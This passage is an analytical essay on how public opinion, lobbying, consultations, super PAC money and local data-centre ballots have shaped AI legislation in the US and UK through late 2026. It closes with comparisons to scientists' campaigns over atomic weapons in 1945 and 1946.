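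The experiment tested how lawmakers respond to an approach from an organisation, not to pressure from voters, so it mainly supports the case for an inside strategy. It suggests that legislators will look at a think tank's material about AI without a public campaign behind it. Legislators were especially likely to engage if their state had not yet passed an AI law. Those in legislatures with more staff and resources were also especially likely to engage, although legislatures with few staff presumably need outside information most.

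*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports on surveys of city, county and other local officials in 2022 and 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 per cent in the first survey to 74 per cent in the second, and became the majority view among Republicans as well as Democrats. Fifty-two per cent of officials said they did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI.

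Pew's surveys show that the public became more concerned about AI over roughly the same period. Officials may have been following their voters, but both groups may also have been reacting to ChatGPT, which appeared between the two surveys of officials. Those surveys covered only local officials, so they are weak evidence about Congress. They do suggest that many officials share the public's wish for regulation, and that campaigners may need to give them a specific proposal and a reason to prioritize it more than they need to change their minds.

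### When governments ask for comments

Governments sometimes invite the public to comment on AI policy. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such consultations. The United States asked whether developers should release the weights of powerful models, the numbers people need to run a model themselves. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, and Colombia asked about a national plan for adopting AI.

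| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments received | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Time allowed | 9 weeks in 2023 | 5 weeks in 2024 | 9 days in 2024 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of published comments) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |
| Time from closing date to government's report | 5 months | 4 months | 6 days |

The American consultation received about one comment for every million people. The United States, Australia and Colombia did little to publicise their consultations, although Australia also held 12 meetings, including an online one with 345 participants. The American notice contained 9 main questions and 52 more detailed ones, and few people tried to answer them all. In Colombia, one respondent had trouble finding the draft.

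Aaronson and Moreno judged that none of the governments was responsive. Colombia said comments had improved its plan, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not identify any changes. The American agency acknowledged the comments without explaining how they had affected its report. Australia did more, matching concerns to planned measures, replying to particular submissions, and setting up a temporary expert group.

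However, a government can use comments without saying so. Many anonymous commenters wanted open models to stay open, and the American report advised against restricting them for the time being. The commenters may have influenced the agency, or it may have reached the same view independently. The study is therefore better evidence that governments did not explain how they used the comments than that they ignored them.

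The White House drew far more interest in early 2025 when it asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, and it published 10,068 responses. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) found that companies mostly wanted light regulation and federal preemption, while civil society groups stressed safety, accountability and civil liberties. People chose whether to respond, so a random poll of a thousand adults would be a better guide to American opinion, although the paper describes the responses as a representative snapshot of it.

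IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, says the final plan went further than commenters had suggested in promising faster permits for data centres, partly by weakening environmental rules. President Trump had already ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI before anyone commented, so the parts of the plan that match the companies' wishes don't prove that their comments had any effect.

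Research on how agencies treat public comments is discouraging for campaigners. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments were not accompanied by a change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject, partly to protect a rule against legal challenges. Other research finds that agencies do respond to comments, but that businesses have the most influence and mass campaigns have little measurable effect. Respondents to a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators said they valued data and technical recommendations.

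Few ordinary citizens submit detailed comments. Tran and colleagues gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They set aside 10,452 as too short to contain much substance, and individuals had written about 80 per cent of those. Among the longer comments, universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources than businesses did, after allowing for length. Experts outside industry can therefore compete with companies on evidence. A campaign that wants to influence an agency would probably do better to help a few specialists write detailed comments than to send thousands of identical ones.

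Even long comments may reach officials with some of their content missing. Canada used language models to sort and summarise responses to its 2025 consultation on AI strategy, and a spokesperson did not tell BetaKit, a technology news site, how the government had weighted the responses. Mahajan's *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI mediated public consultation* compared the official summaries on two topics with what 2,861 participants had written. The summaries generally reflected the responses better than random text of the same length, although the strength of that result depended on the model used to measure it. They were worst at covering criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and those who oversee it.

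The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* reports that in a 2023 survey across mostly wealthy countries, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt the opinions expressed in a public consultation. Slightly more than one in three thought it would change a policy that a majority opposed. These low expectations weaken the argument that citizens can leave AI to regulators and still correct them through official channels.

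### When opinion matters most

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that as AI becomes a subject of mass politics, public preferences increasingly limit what elected officials can credibly propose. The paper does not test this claim, because it measures what citizens want, not how officials respond. General research on responsiveness finds that public opinion has the most influence when the issue is salient, the demand is clear and organised opposition is weak.

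Of the factors that may affect whether lawmakers follow public opinion, the evidence is best for salience, or how much attention an issue gets. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with 39 policies across the American states. State policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time, but did so more often on salient issues. Pepper Culpepper found a similar pattern in the rules on corporate takeovers in several countries. Managers usually got the rules they wanted while the subject was obscure, because few politicians cared about it and the managers understood it best. Their advantage shrank when voters began to pay attention.

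AI now gets a great deal of news coverage, but few Americans base their vote on it. On Culpepper's account, this gives companies a chance to win the detailed decisions, such as who tests a model and what counts as a pass. Scientists and safety advocates with access to officials get a chance too, but the experts with the most money and staff work for the companies.

A clear demand helps because lawmakers can tell whether they have met it. The New Mexico legislators had to vote for or against one rebate, and the callers in Michigan named one bill. "Develop AI carefully" is vaguer, so a lawmaker can agree with it, vote for a study commission and expect no complaints. A ban on superintelligence is clearer, although a law would still have to define the term. But many of the Americans who want caution prefer regulation to a halt, so the clearest demand may not have the most support.

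Weak opposition is the hardest condition to meet. In Gilens and Page's data, the positions of interest groups helped to predict which proposals succeeded, even after accounting for what citizens wanted. AI companies and their investors have strong reasons to resist rules that would slow them down. But they do not always agree with one another, and some of their executives now support pacing, which could weaken resistance to some proposals. They would probably oppose a permanent ban most strongly and be less opposed to rules that all their competitors also had to follow.

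All three conditions can change quickly after an accident or scandal, when voters pay attention and an industry finds it harder to defend itself. Lawmakers may then have to respond within weeks, so Leicht's advice to prepare proposals before heavy job losses occur also applies to accidents and scandals.

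## AI laws, local votes and campaign money

In November 2026, Americans who voted on data centres near their homes almost always chose to restrict them. People who want binding rules for the most advanced AI systems have won modest laws in a few states and nothing from Congress. General research on how governments respond to public opinion would predict this difference, because voters face a clear question about a data centre and can see its drawbacks. But officials often had other reasons for their decisions, so public opinion may have had little influence even when a decision matched the polls.

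### California's two bills

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems, and aimed to prevent disasters such as an attack on the electricity grid. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which asks much less of companies:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
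|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 training operations, with the heaviest duties for companies earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Required | Required |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of the computing cost of training, if the violation caused harm | $1 million |

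For a model that cost $100 million to train, the first fine under SB 1047 could have reached $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

The results of polls on SB 1047 depended heavily on who wrote the question. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, mentioned safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, and found that a large majority of Californians supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, mentioned fines for small start-ups and jobs leaving the state, and found more opponents than supporters. Many respondents had probably never heard of the bill before the interviewer described it. Californians clearly wanted some regulation of AI, but it is hard to tell from these polls whether they wanted this bill.

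Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and that it might give the public false confidence. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, as had Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Newsom could not run for governor again, so Californians could not punish him for the veto in the next governor's race.

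He then asked a group of academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise him. Their June 2025 report recommended that developers publish safety information, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and SB 53 follows much of that advice. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. Direct work with policymakers explains this law better than public pressure does, although wide support for regulation made it safer to sign.

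SB 53 is also relevant to Nate Soares's disagreement with a friend who helped draft SB 1047. The friend thought a milder bill might have become law, and SB 53, which was milder, later did. But by then Newsom had a report from his own experts, and the fight over SB 1047 may have made SB 53 look moderate.

New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, including much lower fines. Illinois also has a frontier AI law. The federal draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026 appears to draw on the three states' modest rules, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

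### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Senators opposed the moratorium less strongly than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz of Texas, its main supporter in the Senate, had negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. She abandoned the deal shortly before the vote, and Cruz voted to remove the moratorium too once it was sure to fail. Blackburn was worried about child safety and about a Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors had also objected.

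The vote went the way most Americans lean. Hendrix reports that in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey early the next year, 65 per cent of respondents, and 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But the attorneys general and governors were also defending their own states' powers, and they had much more direct access to senators than most voters. Public support for regulation probably helped them win.

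Supporters of preemption have kept trying:

| Date | Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A ban on state AI rules in the annual defence bill | House Republicans failed to attach it |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which threatens states with lawsuits and the loss of some broadband funds | The Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state laws |
| March 2026 | A White House framework for a national standard | It changed no state law by itself |
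| June 2026 | The Great American AI Act, a draft that would override state laws on developing AI models for three years | Its authors split it into separate bills |
| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws | The commission asked for public comments |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties on developers in three areas | One of its authors began rewriting it in November |

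In Semafor's *Debatable*, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, explains part of the resistance to the defence bill proposal by saying she wanted a national minimum standard that states could exceed. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that governors as different as Ron DeSantis of Florida and Gavin Newsom of California raised similar objections to the executive order. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that after the first two legislative defeats, the White House and House Republican leaders planned to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills. Lawmakers who voted against preemption would then have appeared to oppose protecting children.

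None of these attempts had become a statute by the end of November 2026, but federal pressure can weaken state laws without one. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate.

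The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, also a Republican, unseated a state senator in the June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Voters may have chosen him for other reasons, but defying the White House on AI did not stop him from winning. His victory could not revive the bill that year.

Colorado replaced its AI act before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Its own working group had recommended changes, so the lawsuits were not the only cause. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, as saying that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". In Connecticut, by contrast, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI bill even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had asked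 him in May to veto it.

That association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most bills on any subject fail, so the other 88 per cent did not necessarily fail because of industry lobbying.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI has tested whether lawmakers will act on extinction risk from AI if someone tells them about it. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the group's plan, claims in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most policymakers and laypeople had never heard of this risk or of what it would take to prevent superintelligence. He thinks other organisations have wasted effort on looking respectable when they should have been informing people.

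The British campaign began in late 2024. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. The statement cites warnings of extinction, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. About three staff members worked directly on the British briefings. They held more than 160 meetings, and roughly half of the politicians they met who had not already supported the campaign then signed.

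The post's co-authors disclose a conflict of interest, since they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. They compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year, compared with about 94 a year for ControlAI. But the campaigns asked for different commitments, and a politician risks little by signing a general statement.

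Only 93 of the 125 signers sat in the Westminster parliament, about half of them in the House of Commons. The others belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which cannot pass UK-wide laws. A commenter on *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* had earlier counted 35 MPs among 112 signers, about 5 per cent of the Commons. He doubted that 35 was impressive, because a February motion about the dangers of chatbots had 33 MPs' signatures. He also looked up five of the MPs who signed ControlAI's statement and found only one, Ben Lake, discussing superintelligence.

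Another commenter said that a politician might sign a vague statement after hearing about the problem for the first time, but would have to accept much more of the argument to vote for a law that costs companies money. Alfour replied that he wanted a series of increasingly difficult public steps. That is a reasonable plan, and the first steps have happened.

British lawmakers have taken some of the later steps:

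- The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk.
- In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered it by early May.
- Sobel also introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law, because parliament gives them so little time.

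None of these had changed British law when last reported, although the public already supported regulation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a finding that 89 per cent of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, while the government's own AI bill stalls.

Access to ministers may matter more. The government decides which bills get most of the time in the Commons, and backbenchers who have signed a statement cannot outvote it if it prefers to wait. Companies concentrate on the government. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI, though ministers may have good reasons to meet companies.

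The same post allows a rough comparison between the inside strategy and public outreach. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which by the post's estimate led directly to between five and ten signatures. That is 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature for the inside strategy. The emails took less staff time, though, and messages from constituents may have made politicians more willing to accept a meeting.

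ControlAI says its US staff, equivalent to 1.2 full-time workers, briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. It also says it has helped citizens send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. Congress has passed no law on superintelligence. Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban it, but a book reportedly persuaded him, so there is no good reason to credit the briefings.

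ControlAI's own experience supports a weaker version of Alfour's claim about ignorance. The group says its staff "often" meet lawmakers who had never heard of the risks. Showing that most lawmakers hadn't would require surveying a representative sample before any briefing. Those who accept a meeting may know more than their colleagues because they are interested in the subject, or less because those who decline think they already understand it. Many lawmakers evidently could still learn something basic from a short conversation, but telling them about the risks was not enough to produce a law.

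### The campaign against Alex Bores

AI companies and their critics spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give directly to candidates. Leading the Future, which opposes most state regulation of AI, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Its main rival, Public First Action, which wants more government oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Leading the Future's affiliate Think Big made Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, its first major target.

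Bores lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress on 23 June. With most votes counted, Micah Lasher had 39 per cent and Bores 35. The result looks like a victory for industry money until one adds up the spending on both sides, as reported in Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*:

| Spender | Side | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | Over $8 million |
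| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Lasher | At least $10 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network | For Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by a crypto executive | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people in AI safety | For Bores | $2.5 million |

Pro-safety groups spent more than twice as much for Bores as Leading the Future spent against him. With Bloomberg's money included, the two sides were about equal.

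Lasher also had endorsements from Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and Governor Hochul, for whom he had worked. Bores's chance of winning on a prediction market rose from 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31 per cent on the day before the vote. The attacks may have helped him by bringing national publicity, or he may have been a better candidate than traders first thought.

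The primary was also a poor measure of voters' views on AI. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at the software company Palantir, among other things. Lasher supported a national moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he told the two big AI companies that he would not take his cues from them. Voters could therefore choose between two critics of the industry, although only Bores had made the safety of advanced systems central to his campaign.

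A super PAC can still influence politicians without changing the result. Other candidates who saw $8 million spent against one legislator may have decided to avoid the subject, though their silence would be very hard to measure. Transformer compares the strategy to that of the crypto industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, when he lost his seat. Two years later he won the state's other Senate seat while attacking his opponent over data centres, so this kind of deterrence doesn't always last.

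### Money in the November elections

By November both networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Both had backed some primary winners. A Public First PAC had spent more than $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who beat a challenger from the left in March. Leading the Future had spent over $300,000 on Representative Jared Moskowitz of Florida, who kept his seat in November. But most of the candidates Leading the Future supported in the general election had safe seats, so its success rate is weak evidence of what its money achieved.

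In South Carolina, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham in the last weeks of the race. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, concluded that being "pro-data center can't help you". But Graham was already in trouble when the money arrived, so her loss makes spending look less effective than it is.

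Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. He has many political interests besides AI, and the country was swinging strongly to the Democrats. In another year, the same spending might have saved several of these candidates. Still, the results make it hard to believe that money alone can protect politicians whom voters associate with the AI industry.

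### Forty-seven votes on data centres

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. The side that wanted restrictions won all but one. Lundry, who built a tracker for these measures, counted about 260,000 votes, 73 per cent of them for restriction.

Other totals are lower, but none changes the result much. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, count 41 measures and report that the restricting side lost one. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives about 33 restrictive measures that passed. That figure fits Lundry's if it leaves out the 13 measures on which "yes" meant allowing a data centre, all of which voters rejected (33 + 13 = 46).

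In February, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of farmland for a data centre. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed during the summer, but about 80 per cent of voters still voted to overturn every rezoning. In Ashville, Ohio, a similar share voted to overturn the village's agreement with EdgeConneX for two data centres and a gas plant.

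Support for restriction varied with the kind of question:

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on a tax break | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
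| General rules that never mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

The only defeat for restriction came in the last group, in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 per cent of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, approved a requirement for public votes on big developments, but with only 55 per cent in favour. Voters were much surer about data centres than about procedural rules. Most proposals for governing frontier AI, such as outside audits and incident reports, are procedural.

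The places that voted were not a random sample of the country, since several of the measures exist only because angry residents organised them. Even so, the overall 73 per cent is close to the 76 per cent of voters in exit polls who opposed a data centre in their own community. Lundry also cites a Stockton University poll that found more opposition to data centres closer to home. New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 per cent on data centres nationally, but 52 per cent opposed them in their state and 65 per cent in their own town.

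The rezoning votes overturned council decisions. The ten advisory votes are not binding, though a council that ignores 81 per cent of its voters takes a risk. Electricity bills, noise and water explain the landslides better than fear of superintelligence does, so these 260,000 votes should not be counted as votes on frontier AI.

### Abbott's change of position

Governor Greg Abbott of Texas said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the advocacy group Public Citizen found the state was still issuing some, and that Texas then shut down the automatic system responsible. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause one "in name only", promised a real moratorium, and won the election.

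Abbott's reversal is better evidence of public influence than his defeat. He changed an official policy before anyone had voted, presumably because he expected the old one to lose him support. His defeat has too many possible causes to be clear evidence. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, called the election a referendum on Trump and his economy. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thought Abbott might have done better by acting earlier and more firmly, but doubted that he would have won.

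A late reversal can also fail because voters do not believe it. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, had similarly changed his view of data centres, and he lost the Senate race. Voters who cared about the issue could choose Democrats who had opposed the industry for longer.

According to *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), the new governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all Democrats, have promised moratoriums on new data centres. If they keep those promises, opposition to data centres will have moved from town ballots to state policy in some of the industry's most important states.

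### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would do much of what MIRI and ControlAI want. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes its main steps:

1. It would permanently ban superintelligence.
2. It would pause the development of the most advanced AI systems.
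3. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write safety rules, after which development could resume.
4. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system.

According to Landes, the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the bill defines superintelligence as an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or one capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Either part of this definition could lead to a long court dispute. An expert would have to decide which domains count, and it is difficult to test safely whether a system can destroy or disempower humanity.

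The public only partly supports the bill, because many Americans who want AI slowed do not want it stopped. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The day before the bill was announced, Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", though he seems to have meant AI in general.

Six days after the announcement, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. The Associated Press reported that the arrangement was voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The accord came after a summer of serious incidents and a month of alarm, so it may have been a response to public opinion. It also let the companies respond to that alarm without accepting a law, and left Trump free to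 oppose one.

As of November, both versions of the ban (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) were still in committee. If the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January, they will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### After the election

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to hold hearings and pass bills through the House. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if all 56 Democrats voted together. Overriding a veto by Trump takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. A ban on superintelligence would therefore need dozens of Republican votes to overcome a veto.

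By 1 December the new Democratic majority had said it would investigate AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. House members from both parties had formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members, who intend to help write AI bills and advise Congress when AI systems malfunction. Party leaders had not yet agreed on whether to create a special committee on AI, partly because existing committees wanted to keep their powers.

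The most important change was to the FRONTIER Act. Its original version would have stopped states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a new version that would preserve any state law stricter than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted the changes. The election evidently strengthened Trahan's position. This is the clearest sign so far that voters have affected a proposal for frontier AI, even if few of them had such a bill in mind.

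Progress before the election had been slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills from the wider package passed a House committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Binding limits on selling advanced chips to China had better prospects, because both parties' House leaders supported adding some to the annual defence bill. Voters had not asked for these limits, which lawmakers took up because of national security and a scandal at Nvidia.

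Democrats also gained full control of six state governments. The promised moratoriums were not yet policy by 1 December, because the new governors had not taken office and most legislatures do not meet until January.

### Where opinion has reached

Public opinion has been most effective where residents could block a proposal. A town can stop a data centre immediately by refusing the developer permission to build it, but a company doesn't need that kind of permission to train a more capable model.

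Local voters also knew that a data centre could raise their bills and change the view from their windows, and they knew which council had approved it. The danger from a frontier AI system affects everyone, people disagree about its size, and the person who could reduce it may be an executive in another state. It is much easier to organise 5,000 residents against a data centre than 160 million voters against the danger from a frontier system.

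California, New York and Illinois have binding rules on frontier AI systems, but these mostly require companies to publish plans and report problems. Legislators and experts wrote the rules with some companies' agreement, while the public was generally supportive but had little direct role. Public opinion has not yet led to a federal law, a licensing system or a legal limit on how capable an AI system may become.

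The data-centre votes could still slow frontier AI by limiting computing power. Brad Carson called Hinojosa's victory "truly earth-shaking" for AI because so much of the planned construction is in Texas. A lasting moratorium there might slow some developers more than a safety plan required by SB 53 would, but companies can build in other states or abroad.

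## Earlier campaigns about dangerous technology

The outcome of the campaigns over AI is not yet known, but disputes over atomic weapons, recombinant DNA and genetically modified crops have run long enough to compare what campaigners wanted with what governments did. Public pressure stopped or delayed some decisions, though it was rarely the only cause. It was much less effective at producing international agreements.

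### Private appeals in 1945

According to Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive*, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, wrote in 1944 that scientists had a "moral responsibility" to "enlighten public opinion". Wartime secrecy kept them from addressing the public, so they appealed to officials first.

In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind knew nothing about. They thought this gave them a duty to speak. The seven of them, all from the project's Chicago laboratory, reasoned as follows:

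1. Other countries knew the basic physics, so secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years.
2. Having more bombs than an enemy would not prevent a surprise attack.
3. Short of dispersing its cities, the country could be safe only under international control of atomic weapons.
4. Bombing Japan without warning could destroy the trust that such an agreement required.

The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the atomic bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

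Franck and his colleagues were much worse at predicting public opinion. They were certain that once Americans knew what atomic weapons could do, they would support every attempt to make their use impossible. But in October 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombing of Japan and only 17 per cent wanted the United Nations Security Council to control the making of atomic bombs, as Melillo (2023) reports in *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans*.

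Four senior scientists who advised the government, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, rejected the idea of a demonstration. Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, then organised *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), in which he and 69 co-signers asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Szilard handed the petition to a senior colleague, and it reached General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and held on to it until August. An assistant to the Secretary of War then filed it as "Secret", and Truman never saw it.

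An inside strategy can fail this way whenever it must reach the people it needs to persuade through intermediaries. But publicity might not have saved the petition either. Disclosing it would have been a crime, and the October poll gives little reason to think most Americans would have sided with Szilard, although they might have answered differently before the war was won.

### The campaign for civilian control

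After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public, and they soon opposed the May-Johnson bill, which Truman recommended to Congress on 3 October 1945. The bill would have let military officers run a new atomic energy commission and made researchers liable to up to five years in prison for sharing information. Andrew May, its sponsor in the House, allowed one day of hearings.

Scientists travelled to Washington, lobbied members of Congress, founded what became the Federation of American Scientists and asked the public for help. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large union federation supported them, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Representative May agreed to a second day of hearings. Truman withdrew his support for the bill by the end of November, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement in December, according to the American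 Physical Society.

McMahon's bill became the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946 and put five civilian commissioners in charge of making and storing nuclear weapons. The military got a liaison committee, and the president could order the commission to hand weapons over to the military. Congress also tightened the secrecy rules after a spy scandal. Boyer (1998), in *Fallout*, says the Act had only "the appearance of civilian control".

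The public campaign probably helped defeat the May-Johnson bill, but the same scientists were also lobbying Congress, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the two. Truman also had other reasons to back away from the bill. One of his officials had listed its faults, and the War Department had sent it to Congress without the usual review by other agencies. The scientists were also trying to block a bill, which is easier than passing one.

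### The failure of international control

In February 1946 William Higinbotham, the federation's chairman, asked the advertising industry's public service council to promote international control of atomic energy. From late summer, hosts of popular radio programmes read out the council's messages. One told listeners to read the newspapers and form discussion groups, because their votes might someday help decide whether atomic energy was used for war or peace.

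Melillo blames the campaign's failure on disagreements among the scientists, a shortage of money for printed material, and the lack of anything specific for listeners to do. These are plausible weaknesses. She also calls the campaign the scientists' best hope of persuading Truman to keep negotiating with the Soviet Union. But even if it had persuaded him, an agreement would also have required the consent of Stalin, who was building his own bomb and was not accountable to American voters.

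The scientists relied heavily on fear. The chemist Harold Urey opened a magazine article with "I write this to frighten you." Boyer argues that many Americans decided they would be safest with more and bigger bombs, the opposite of what Urey intended. When Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, the public overwhelmingly backed him. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, wrote a year later that the scientists had left people "half-educated", because they had taught them how terrible the bomb was but not that negotiation offered the best escape. The Soviet test and the Cold War would have increased support for the hydrogen bomb anyway, and Boyer cannot show how much the scientists added to it.

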